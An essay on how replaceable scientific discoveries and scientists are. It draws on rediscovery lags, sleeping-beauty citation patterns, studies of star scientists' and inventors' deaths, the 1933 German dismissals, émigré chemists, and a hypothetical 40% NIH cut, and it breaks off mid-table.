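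Coulomb rediscovered Cavendish's law quickly, but with weaker evidence. Cavendish placed a metal globe inside a hollow metal sphere, joined the two with a wire and electrified them. He then removed the wire and the outer sphere and found no charge on the globe. This can happen only if the force follows the inverse-square law exactly, and he calculated that he would have detected a charge if the power differed from two by more than 1/50. Coulomb measured the force directly with a delicate balance, which left more room for error. In the 1830s William Snow Harris, a prominent British electrician, claimed that the law did not hold in general, and in 1845 William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) had to defend it. *History, mathematics and physics* (2026) finds that views of the law's status varied widely before 1870.

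In 1873 Maxwell wrote that the absence of charge inside a conductor was far better evidence for the inverse-square law than Coulomb's measurements. He did not yet know that Cavendish had done the experiment, and he mentioned no careful attempt at it by anyone else. He and his student Donald McAlister repeated it in 1877 and put the possible error in the exponent at no more than 1/21,600. Coulomb had established the law 12 years after Cavendish's experiment, but about a century passed before anyone else did the best test of it.

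Ohm's law took so long to rediscover partly because earlier researchers lacked the right instruments. Cavendish had no meter for electric current, so he passed shocks through his own body and judged when two felt equally strong. Georg Ohm had a steady source of current and a magnetic needle to measure it, which made the law much easier to find.

Maxwell believed that if Cavendish had published his notes, "the science of electrical measurement would have been developed much earlier". Maxwell had spent five years on Cavendish's papers and had become an enthusiast, so he may have overrated them. Falconer notes that other scientists generally neglected even the work Cavendish did publish. The notes might have been neglected too, as Mendel's paper was.

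### Premature discoveries

Stent called a discovery premature if its implications "cannot be connected by a series of simple logical steps" to generally accepted knowledge. His main example is the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Geneticists knew of it, but most chemists thought DNA was a chain of four units repeated in the same order, and nobody could see how such a chain could carry information. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to Avery.

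By 1952 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four bases vary between species. That year Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA enters and most of its protein stays outside. Their experiment had an immediate effect because biologists could now make sense of it. According to Stent, Avery was eight years early, and the growth of molecular genetics did not depend on him.

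If Stent is right, the first person to find a premature result adds little, since others can't use it until the missing knowledge is available, and by then somebody else may be about to find the same result. He also thought that scientists are usually right to ignore such results. His examples from his own time included experiments that seemed to show animals acquiring memories from extracts of other animals' tissue. Few neurophysiologists tried to check them, and Stent conceded that the results might be false.

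Stent's critics dispute the Avery case. Wyatt argued in 1975 that the obstacles were purely technical, according to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025). The geneticist Joshua Lederberg answered Stent in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity'*, a note that Scientific American did not publish. Lederberg's own career is good evidence against Stent, because Avery's finding helped him to a major discovery within two years, even though most geneticists could not use it. As a student he read Avery's paper soon after it came out, and it sharpened his interest in how bacteria reproduce. In 1946 he and Edward Tatum discovered that bacteria exchange genes, and Lederberg later shared a Nobel Prize for this work.

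In *Postmature scientific discovery?*, Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986) call a discovery postmature, the opposite of premature, if scientists could have made and understood it much earlier than they did. Scientists had the methods to discover gene exchange in bacteria by 1908, but bacteriologists took it for granted that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, and geneticists worked on larger organisms. For 38 years, there was almost no chance that anyone would discover the exchange. Merton counted attention from enough investigators among the conditions that make a discovery virtually inevitable, and in this case that attention was missing.

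Without Lederberg, the discovery would not necessarily have taken another 38 years, because Tatum had come to the problem independently and for different reasons. But Tatum might still have failed. Only about 5% of strains of the bacterium *E. coli* exchange genes detectably with the methods of 1946, and a researcher who tried a few of the other strains might well have given up.

### Sleeping beauties

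A sleeping beauty is a paper that other researchers seldom cite for years and then suddenly cite a great deal. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this for 22 million papers with what they call the beauty coefficient. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, *c*₀, to its highest yearly count, *c*ₘ, which it reaches at age *t*ₘ. The height of the line at age *t* is

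ℓₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀) × *t*/*t*ₘ

The coefficient adds up how far the actual citations, *c*ₜ, fall below the line each year, divided by the citations in that year (or by 1 if there were none):

*B* = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *t*ₘ, of (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

Here is the calculation for an invented paper whose citations peak at ten a year after five years.

| Age | Citations | Line | Shortfall | Divided by | Contribution |
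|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The total is 13. The paper "awakens" at age 4, when its citations are furthest below the line. If its citations had risen steadily along the line, *B* would be 0. A paper with no citations for 50 years and then 100 in one year would have a *B* of 2,450.

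Ke and colleagues found that scores form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and other papers. About 1% of papers scored above 33, and the top thousand scored above about 318. Chance does not explain the high scores. When the researchers shuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, the highest score was 30, but one real physics paper scored 1,722.

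They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield had called it a myth in 2004, after finding that nearly all significant papers from 1980 were well cited within three to five years. The two findings are compatible, because a continuous range can still have very few papers at its far end. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years becomes a sleeping beauty.

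The 15 papers with the highest scores awakened 46 to 101 years after publication, with a median of 67. Seven are in chemistry, five in physics and two in statistics. For about 80% of the top thousand papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

These long delays are weak evidence about replaceability, because the researchers who ended them found the old paper rather than making the discovery again. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958, and citations to it rose sharply from 2007. Without the recipe, chemists who suddenly needed the material would have had to work out their own, which might have taken months. The 49 years measure only how long it was before many people wanted the material.

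An idea can also be widely used while the paper that first described it is rarely cited. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, took 101 years to become widely cited. But Harold Hotelling developed the method independently after 32 years, in 1933, and statisticians have used it since.

The classification also depends on the definition. Mir and Ausloos examined a 1980 paper in which Garfield described delayed recognition. Other researchers cited it only ten times in its first 25 years and then 20 times from 2007 to 2010. This makes it a sleeping beauty under the criteria of Anthony van Raan, who coined the term in 2004, but not under Garfield's, which require a tenfold rise in citations. Van Raan revived interest in the subject without citing Garfield's paper, so the revival may have owed little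 to it.

### The results that nobody recovered

The neglected results with the clearest dates took much longer to rediscover than the secret results, which took about four years on average. The last case in the table, from Orosz and Vértessy's *What's in a name?* (2021), is a network of membranes inside muscle cells that Emilio Veratti saw in 1902 and others rediscovered with electron microscopes.

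| Result | First discovery | Rediscovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of inheritance | Mendel, 1866 | De Vries, Correns, 1900 | 34 years |
| Inverse-square law of electric force | Cavendish, 1773 | Coulomb, 1785 | 12 years |
| Ohm's law | Cavendish, 1781 | Ohm, 1827 | 46 years |
| Effect of insulators on stored charge | Cavendish, 1770s | Faraday, 1837 | about 60 years |
| Membrane network in muscle cells | Veratti, 1902 | 1960s | about 60 years |

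The average lag is about 42 years, which would mean an annual rediscovery probability of about 2.4%. Neglected results took longer to rediscover than secret ones partly because agencies hide results they expect rivals to want, while scientists tend to neglect results they have no use for. A result that many people are looking for would therefore probably be rediscovered in less than 42 years.

This estimate of the wait is too short for neglected results in general because it leaves out the longest waits, as the historical lists do. Suppose each neglected result has a 2% chance of being rediscovered each year, so that the average wait is 50 years, and a historian looks at a set of these results 50 years after their discovery. Scientists will have rediscovered about 64% of them, after an average of 21 years. A historian who uses only these would estimate a rate of nearly 5% a year, more than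 twice the true rate.

Rediscoveries leave out any important topics that never re-emerged. Orosz and Vértessy overlook this when they write that rediscoveries show that important topics necessarily re-emerge. Even Cavendish's notes were nearly lost, and Maxwell spent four years trying to trace them after Harris died. Citation studies have a similar gap. Ke and colleagues had records of 35 million papers but left out the 36% that nobody had cited.

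A smaller bias runs in the other direction. A result that someone rediscovers after two years seldom becomes a famous case of neglect, so the shortest waits are missing too. Historians also remember the first of several early discoverers best, which makes the wait look longer than it was. This happened with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

### Discoveries said to be far ahead of their time

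In forum threads from 2019 and 2024, people interested in how individuals affect science suggested examples of discoveries that nobody else had been close to making. The list in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* begins with Shannon's information theory, special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. For Shannon, the argument is that the closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist, was 20 years old and lacked the core ideas, and that nobody seems to have come much closer in the meantime.

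Norbert Wiener independently arrived at Shannon's formula for entropy, a measure of information, in the same year, 1948. *New identities for the Shannon-Wiener entropy function with applications* (Bruen, 2021) repeats this observation from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi and adds that Ludwig Boltzmann had used essentially the same formula in physics about half a century earlier. This shows that the formula was replaceable, but it doesn't show this for Shannon's theorems on how much information a noisy channel can carry reliably, which are the larger part of his achievement. Wiener's work makes it likely that somebody would have reached them, but perhaps in pieces and over several years. Stent similarly argued that without Watson and Crick, different people would have found DNA's double strand, the bonds between the strands and the pairing rules one at a time.

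Several contributors thought general relativity a better example than special relativity, which Einstein considered ripe for discovery. One repeated a physicist's estimate that without Einstein the general theory would not have been found until the 1970s, but admitted that this was hearsay. Another objected that David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations in 1915. But Hilbert joined late and built on Einstein's work, which had begun in 1907 with the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. So somebody else could have finished the theory by 1915, but we don't know how long it would have taken anyone else to start it.

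For penicillin and germ theory, the argument relies on how long each discovery had been possible. About 30 years before anyone pursued penicillin as a medicine, scientists had noticed that moulds kill bacteria. Microscopes were two centuries old when Pasteur did his work. A contributor objected that Ignaz Semmelweis had already shown that doctors could prevent deaths in a maternity ward by disinfecting their hands. Semmelweis had only part of the theory, but his work makes Pasteur look less isolated.

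A long gap before a discovery is weak evidence that, without the discoverer, there would have been another long gap after it. When de Vries reported the laws of inheritance in 1900, Correns already had the same result, even though nobody had reported them in the 34 years since Mendel.

Another commenter suggested the stronger test of whether experts hail a lost result as a major advance when it turns up. The commenter's hypothetical example was Fermat's own proof of his Last Theorem being found in an attic in 1950. Cavendish's notes nearly passed this test. When Thomson saw them in 1849, he called them "a most valuable mine of results". He was most impressed by a measurement showing that a metal disc holds 1/1.57 as much charge as a sphere of the same radius. But by then Thomson could calculate the ratio from theory, as 1/1.571.

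## What happens after a leading scientist dies

A rediscovery shows that someone else could have produced a particular result. To learn how replaceable a scientist is, economists have studied what others produced after a leading researcher died.

Deaths are useful for studying the effect of losing a scientist because they usually have nothing to do with the state of the field. Scientists who change subject or leave for industry may do so because their field is running out of good problems, in which case the field would have declined even if they had stayed.

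Output may still change after a death for other reasons, such as the age of the surviving colleagues. Researchers therefore compare them with similar people who did not lose a colleague. Suppose a dead scientist's colleagues go from 100 papers a year to 90, while the comparison group goes from 100 to 98. The colleagues' output would presumably have fallen to 98 anyway, so the death accounts for the difference between 98 and 90, or about 8%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the output of both groups would have changed in the same way without the death. Researchers can check whether the two groups had similar trends before the death, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar afterward.

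### The collaborators left behind

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) classed 10,349 American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, as stars based on their grants, citations, patents, awards or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The economists followed 5,267 of the dead stars' coauthors at American medical schools, and matched nearly all of them to scientists with similar careers and publication records who had coauthored with living stars.

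After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5%. The loss became clear after three or four years, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering. When the economists assigned made-up death dates to the comparison group, they found no effect.

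A 5% loss is small for one person, but the average star had 47 of these coauthors. Together they lost roughly the output of two or three people, in addition to everything the star would have written.

Some coauthors lost much more than others. The figures below follow from the study's estimates.

| Coauthors | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Topics overlapped most with the star's (top quarter) | −17% |
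| Less overlap | −6% |
| Star was in the most-cited quarter | −11% |
| Star was less cited | −3% |
| Only ever shared the middle of an author list with the star | +1% |
| Other coauthors | −9% |

Only the difference between the first two rows is statistically significant by the usual standard. Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and former trainees did no worse than other coauthors. Coauthors of stars who had seats or contacts on the panels that award federal grants did no worse than coauthors of other stars. If stars had mattered mainly because they helped their coauthors get grants, these groups should have lost the most.

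Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas". The timing suggests that they lost ideas rather than joint projects, since the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier. But "irreplaceable" is too strong, because the study covers only people who had worked with the star. Someone else may have had the same ideas, and the economists suggest that another group might expand as the star's group shrinks.

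Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied 63 unexpected deaths of eminent life scientists between 1995 and 2008, some of which may also be in the earlier sample. They measured the distance between two scientists by the journals each had published in, treating journals as close if they cited similar work. High-quality output fell significantly only among the coauthors closest to the scientist who died, which agrees with the earlier result on overlapping topics. The number of papers fell more among the closest and the most distant coauthors than among those in between.

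Si and Wang's explanation is that a close coauthor loses a source of ideas, while a distant one loses a skill that is hard to find elsewhere. The evidence for the loss among distant coauthors is weaker, because in one analysis they published more after the death. Si and Wang attribute that increase to the statistical method.

### The field without its star

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) extended the analysis to scientists who had never worked with the star. The title is a popular version of the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The study used a larger pool of 12,935 stars, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. About 41% of the deaths were sudden and 51% followed a long illness, and the main results held for both kinds.

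To define a star's subfields, the economists took each paper from the star's last five years that listed the star last, as is usual for the head of a laboratory. They then used PubMed's tool for finding related articles, which compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and treated the articles it returned for each paper as one subfield. They avoided relying on citations or shared authorship because a death could change both.

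Ira Herskowitz, who studied the genetics of yeast, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He was last author of 12 papers from 1998 to 2002, each of which defines a subfield in the data. One of these subfields, based on a paper about how yeast forms spores, contains 72 related articles.

The 452 stars contributed 3,076 subfields to the study. To build a comparison group, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year as the stars' papers, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star of similar age. One match for Herskowitz's paper on spores was a paper on hepatitis C from Alan Perelson's laboratory. The comparison group consisted of the 31,142 subfields around these matching papers. Publication in the two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths.

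| Papers in the subfield by | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| The star's past coauthors | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2% |

Coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers. For every 100 papers, they published about two fewer, while other scientists published nearly eight more. The estimated combined rise of 5.2% is too imprecise to rule out no change. The fall among coauthors is also less certain than it looks. NBER's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), a summary of an early version, puts the fall at about 40%, and in the published paper the economists find a smaller fall when they combine all of a star's subfields into one.

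These figures exclude the star's own papers, before and after the death. If the star wrote 5% of a subfield's papers, a 5.2% rise among everyone else would almost exactly replace them. If the star wrote 10%, the same rise would replace only about half. So the volume of work probably recovers in many subfields, but less completely than the 8.6% suggests.

The extra papers were unusually influential. The next table shows the change in the number of papers by scientists who had never worked with the star, grouped by how the papers ranked in citations among all papers from the same year.

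| Citation rank | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | +38% |
| Next 4% | +26% |
| Next 20% | +13% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Bottom quarter | −3% |

The changes in the bottom three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but brought in knowledge from outside it. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by 14%, while the number that did cite such work showed no clear change. Papers that cited the star increased by 8%, and papers that did not increased by 16%. The newcomers also relied on more recent research, though they seldom overturned what the subfield already accepted.

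### Replacing output and replacing a result

Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, and a field can replace its lost papers without replacing any of the lost results. Suppose a star would have solved five problems in the next five years. After the star's death, newcomers might solve the same five problems, or they might solve five others instead. Both cases would produce the same number of papers and might produce the same number of citations.

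The newcomers worked on topics close to the star's, so they may have answered some of the same questions. But they used other sources, and the star's coauthors, who were best placed to finish the star's projects, published a fifth less in the subfield. This looks more like pursuing similar goals in a different way than continuing the star's programme. For a doctor who wants a treatment for a disease, a different approach may do just as well. But if the star was about to discover a particular enzyme, that enzyme could still be undiscovered years later.

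The loss of a new field would be even harder to detect. The economists built each subfield around a paper that the star had already published. If the star would have opened up a new field the following year, no paper exists to define it, so its absence doesn't lower any of their counts. If Claude Shannon had died in 1947, a year before he published his theory of information, the output of the fields he had worked in might have stayed almost the same.

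A direct test of replaceability would be to have specialists check whether, and when, anyone later achieved the specific aims in the last grant applications of stars who died. The applications of living stars could serve as the comparison, since many plans fail even when the scientist survives. The studies of stars' deaths don't include such a test, so they don't give an annual probability of rediscovery or show how long rediscovery takes.

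### Whether stars hold other people back

Fields may also grow after a star's death because the star had been keeping other people out. If so, the newcomers would have done some of their work earlier if the star had not been there, so that work did not replace the star's.

There is little sign that stars did this deliberately. Only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), the physicist Aaron Clauset points out that a star doesn't need to use any power, because many people in the field already have a stake in the star's ideas. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adds that scientists have more ideas than time, so they may avoid a project that requires winning over a close-knit group.

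Azoulay and colleagues looked for such barriers by comparing different kinds of subfield. After the death of a star with more citations than the median, papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 13%. For less-cited stars, the estimated rise was 4%, but this was uncertain. Among the highly cited stars, the rise was 22% in subfields with loosely related topics and 7% in those with closely related ones. Also among these stars, the rise was 14% where few of the star's coauthors sat on grant panels, but there was no clear rise where more did.

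These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because who dies is a matter of chance but which fields are close-knit or have friends on grant panels is not. Several of the differences are also too uncertain to rely on. In the online appendix, the rise was only 3% and not statistically significant for the most distinguished quarter of the stars, who were members of the national academies or investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. This fits badly with the idea that famous scientists deter newcomers.

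If stars do deter rivals, counting rivals while a star is alive makes the star look harder to replace than they are. The same bias affected the early crystallographers, who avoided working on each other's proteins. But the average correction would be small. Suppose λ, the expected number of other finders of a result, is 0.1 while the star is alive and rises by 8.6% after the death, in line with the number of papers. The chance that somebody else finds the result then goes from 9.5% to 10.3%. Even if λ rose by 38%, in line with the most-cited papers, the chance would be only 13%.

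Science as a whole did not clearly gain from the deaths either. The newcomers' total output stayed the same, so the papers they added in the star's subfields replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The move could still have been worthwhile if the new papers were better than the ones they replaced, but the economists did not estimate the value of the lost work.

In a 2018 version of the study, the economists wrote that they were not arguing that stars harm science overall. The subfields that grew most after a death were often ones where the star's work had been losing momentum, and a scientist's last years are a poor measure of a whole career. The newcomers were also unusually likely to become stars. Azoulay said in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) that the contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

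### The deaths of inventors

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang expected the deaths of less eminent scientists to affect their coauthors less. Studies of patents suggest that ordinary colleagues can be hard to replace too. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) uses tax and patent records for all American inventors from 1996 to 2012. An early draft of the paper covers 4,714 inventors who died prematurely. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%.

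The loss came mainly from close-knit teams. Jaravel and colleagues attribute it to team-specific capital, the value that two people build by working together and can't transfer to other partners. If they are right, an equally talented substitute would not have made up for the loss at first, because the new pair would have had to build the same experience. In *Superstar Extinction*, by contrast, frequent coauthors did not lose significantly more than occasional ones. The difference may arise because a star's ideas are useful to many people who seldom work with the star, while an inventor's value depends more on a few regular partners.

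An employer can reduce the loss. *Filling the Gap*, a 2025 study, used German employment and patent records for more than 150,000 inventors and identified 845 unexpected deaths. Inventors who lost a partner at another organisation became substantially less productive, but those who lost a partner at their own organisation were hardly affected. The study attributes the difference to the way organisations manage knowledge and hire. How replaceable an inventor is may therefore depend partly on whether the employer kept good records and had the money to recruit. But even if the remaining staff are as productive as before, the firm still loses the inventions the dead inventor would have made.

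A death can also affect how widely people use an existing result. In *Isolating Personal Knowledge Spillovers*, Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück studied patents whose inventors lived in different places, and where one inventor died between the application and the grant. The patents received 26% fewer citations from within 20 miles of the dead inventor than from within 20 miles of the living ones. Differences in the quality of the invention could not explain this gap, because the inventors shared the same patent. The gap shrank with distance and over time.

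The inventors had already finished the work, so their neighbours lost the person who could explain it to them. If a result is hard to understand from the written account, replacing its author may mean finding someone else who can teach it.

### Late careers and large fields

The stars in the 2019 study died at an average age of 61, after publishing an average of 138 papers. Their deaths therefore removed the last part of their careers and left their earlier discoveries in place. If Darwin had died at 61, *On the Origin of Species* would already have been in print for about eleven years, and we could learn very little from his death about how biology would have developed without the theory of natural selection.

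Within the sample, most of the growth in papers by other scientists came from the subfields of stars who died younger, and the effect for older stars was small and uncertain. *Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024), a study of inventors whose collaborators died, suggests two reasons why losing a younger collaborator may be especially harmful. Younger inventors may know newer techniques, and people may put more effort into a working relationship that could last for decades. If the same is true of scientists, studies of established stars understate what colleagues lose when someone dies young. These studies also leave out people who died before doing work that would have made them stars.

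All the evidence on star scientists comes from the life sciences, where many people could move into a gap. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and most worked in small specialties closely related to many others. A yeast geneticist's subfield, for example, can attract people who study similar genes in flies or mice. A specialty of thirty people with no closely related fields lacks such potential recruits, so it could shrink permanently after a death from which a larger field would recover.

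Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of science. In particle physics, whoever controls the expensive equipment may decide who takes over, which probably favours insiders. Newcomers may find it easier to enter fields where people work alone or in very small groups, such as pure mathematics. They could make only a rough check of the idea about particle physics, using subfields with many clinical trials, which also need large organisations. The effects there were similar in size, but the sample was too small for the estimates to be reliable.

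The data end in 2006, so they cover only a short period after some deaths, such as three years for a star who died in 2003. Suppose the star would have found a result at once, and other scientists have a 3% chance of finding it each year. After three years, there is a 91% chance that no one would have found it. A subfield could regain its normal output long before anyone found that result.

Finally, each of these deaths left nearly all the other scientists in place. The newcomers could move into the star's subfield because they still had their own laboratories, students and grants. A dismissal or war that removes a whole department may also remove the likely replacements.

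## Dismissals, wars and funding cuts that remove many researchers at once

The Poisson model gives a rough estimate of how much harder replacement becomes when a field loses many researchers at once. Removing a share of the researchers at random lowers λ, the expected number of finders of a given result, by the same share. The table shows the resulting fall in the number of solved problems.

| Share of researchers removed | Fall in crowded problems solved (λ = 3 before) | Fall in quiet problems solved (λ = 0.3 before) |
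|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4% | 18% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 90% | 73% | 89% |

On crowded problems, losing half the researchers at once causes a fall of 18%, while the effects of fifty separate losses of 1% would add up to about 8%. On quiet problems, the fall is close to proportional whatever the size of the loss, because few of the researchers who find a result have a backup who would otherwise have found it. Studies of single losses are therefore most misleading about crowded problems, where replacement normally works best.

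Real losses of researchers are rarely random. Suppose only three people in a field could prove a certain theorem, and the field loses half its researchers. If each researcher has an independent one-in-two chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three is one in eight. If the three work in the same department and whole departments close, the chance rises to one in two.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

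On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most university professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) found that German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3%, in 1933 and 1934. These 41 were on average seven years younger than the professors who stayed, and their papers had received 47% of the citations to German mathematics professors' work from 1925 to 1932.

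Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, and the University of Berlin lost five of 13. When the education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without its Jewish influence, Hilbert answered that there was really no mathematics there any more.

Most of the posts stayed empty for years. Few suitable mathematicians were unemployed, and appointments were slow. The states also did not want to pay both a new professor's salary and the old one's pension, so a university could fill a chair only if the previous holder gave up his pension rights.

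To study how the dismissals affected the next generation, Waldinger used records of all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. The best students choose the best departments, so simply comparing good and bad departments would mislead. But the dismissals suddenly changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students' ability, so Waldinger could compare their students with those in departments that had lost nobody. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' earlier papers.

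| Outcome for doctoral students | Average | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any work cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6 |

These are large effects, but the one on professorships is weak evidence of lost research, because if a student from a weakened department didn't get a chair, somebody else did. Citations are better evidence, since one mathematician can gain them without another losing as many. They suggest that through the dismissals Germany lost part of the next generation's work as well as that of the 41 professors.

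Losing colleagues affected the professors who stayed much less than it affected young researchers. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) examined physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found no evidence that even very good scientists affected the productivity of others in their department, although good coauthors mattered a great deal. The finding about departments agrees with the studies of star scientists' deaths, in which coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere. Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet know people outside it.

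If the remaining professors produced only as much as before, they did not make up for the missing work, so this result does not show that the dismissed professors were replaceable. A department that had lost half its output kept producing at half its former level until it hired somebody, and how well it recovered depended on whom it hired.

Many German universities also lost buildings to Allied bombs, which allowed Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, to compare the two kinds of damage. Losing 10% of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its physical facilities. The bombed departments recovered, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980, almost fifty years later. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, attributed this lasting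 decline to the lower quality of later hires.

These figures compare departments with each other, so they don't show that German science as a whole was still behind in 1980. Suppose a gifted young physicist who would have gone to Göttingen went to Munich instead. Göttingen's output would be lower and Munich's higher, and the gap between them would overstate the country's loss.

### Emigration and the loss to the world

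A national loss can overstate the world's loss in the same way. German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 chemists between 1933 and 1941, about 17% of the total. Moser and her coauthors traced 26 of them to jobs in the United States, 26 to Britain, and about 30 to other countries. Suppose dismissed scientists had produced 47% of a country's cited work, as the dismissed German mathematicians had, and then produced 80% as much abroad. The country would lose 47% of its cited work, but only about 9% would be lost to the world.

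The émigrés may also have increased other people's output. Moser and colleagues compared 60 American patent classes in chemistry in which at least one émigré chemist held a patent with 106 in which only other German or Austrian chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others. It remained higher into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

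The émigrés may have gone into fields where Americans were about to do well anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever those chemists later went. This gave a rise of 71%. They think the first figure is lower because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. American universities hired biochemists but not organic chemists, and the chemical firm Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

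Even the lower estimate is surprisingly large. The study covers about 1.37 million patents over 51 years, or at least 160 per class each year. If the émigrés' classes were of average size, a 31% rise would mean around 3,000 extra patents a year, while the émigrés themselves never took out many more than ten in a year. The 26 professors seem unlikely to have inspired all of these. Moser and colleagues partly explain the gap by noting that younger refugee chemists worked in the same fields, so the professors' fields also reflect a much larger migration. Some of the rise may have had other causes, since the estimate fell most when they allowed for each class's earlier trend.

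The growth came from Americans who were new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already in the fields did not become more productive. Newcomers also moved in after the deaths of star scientists, so both the arrival and the loss of an eminent person can draw people into a field. The two findings are compatible if the émigrés brought knowledge that few Americans had, while the stars worked in areas where many people already had most of what they needed.

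Soviet mathematicians who emigrated in the 1990s raised American output much less, if at all, because they competed for a limited number of posts and journal pages, whereas the number of patents is not limited in this way. The world's recovery from one country's loss therefore depends partly on whether the receiving country has room for more researchers.

Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, and that 22% of top universities suffered physical destruction. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Research probably fell by more than the number of papers did, because scientists would have done most or all of the work for some of the later papers before the invasion.

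### What a single death leaves in place

In the main study of star scientists' deaths, about 0.12% of the stars died each year. German mathematics lost about 9% of its professors a year for two years, about 75 times that rate. We can learn from the stars' deaths how an otherwise intact field responds, but not at what point this response would fail.

A scientist's death also leaves research funding in place. The American government did not cut its research budget when a star scientist died, so others could compete for the grants the star would have held. In Germany, by contrast, pensions tied up the money for the vacant chairs. A funding cut is worse in this respect because it removes both the researcher and the money for a replacement.

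The effect on training takes longer to appear. The newcomers who moved into the subfields of star scientists who had died had trained under other people, often years before. The doctoral students Waldinger studied took more than seven years on average from starting university to finishing their degree. A field that loses many of its teachers can therefore keep up its output for several years with people who are already trained, and run short of trained people later. A study that stops after five years would miss most of this effect.

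### A smaller National Institutes of Health

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, by about 40%. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study that he, Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat published that year on the effects a cut of that size would have had in the past. The NIH ranks grant applications by expert reviewers' scores. The four economists used these scores to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that a 40% smaller budget would not have covered. They called these grants "at-risk" and looked for links between them and the 557 small-molecule drugs that American regulators approved from 2000 to 2023.

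| Link between a drug's patents and NIH funding | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Patent acknowledges the grant | 40 drugs (7%) | 14 drugs (3%) |
| Patent cites research that the grant paid for | 331 drugs (59%) | 286 drugs (51%) |

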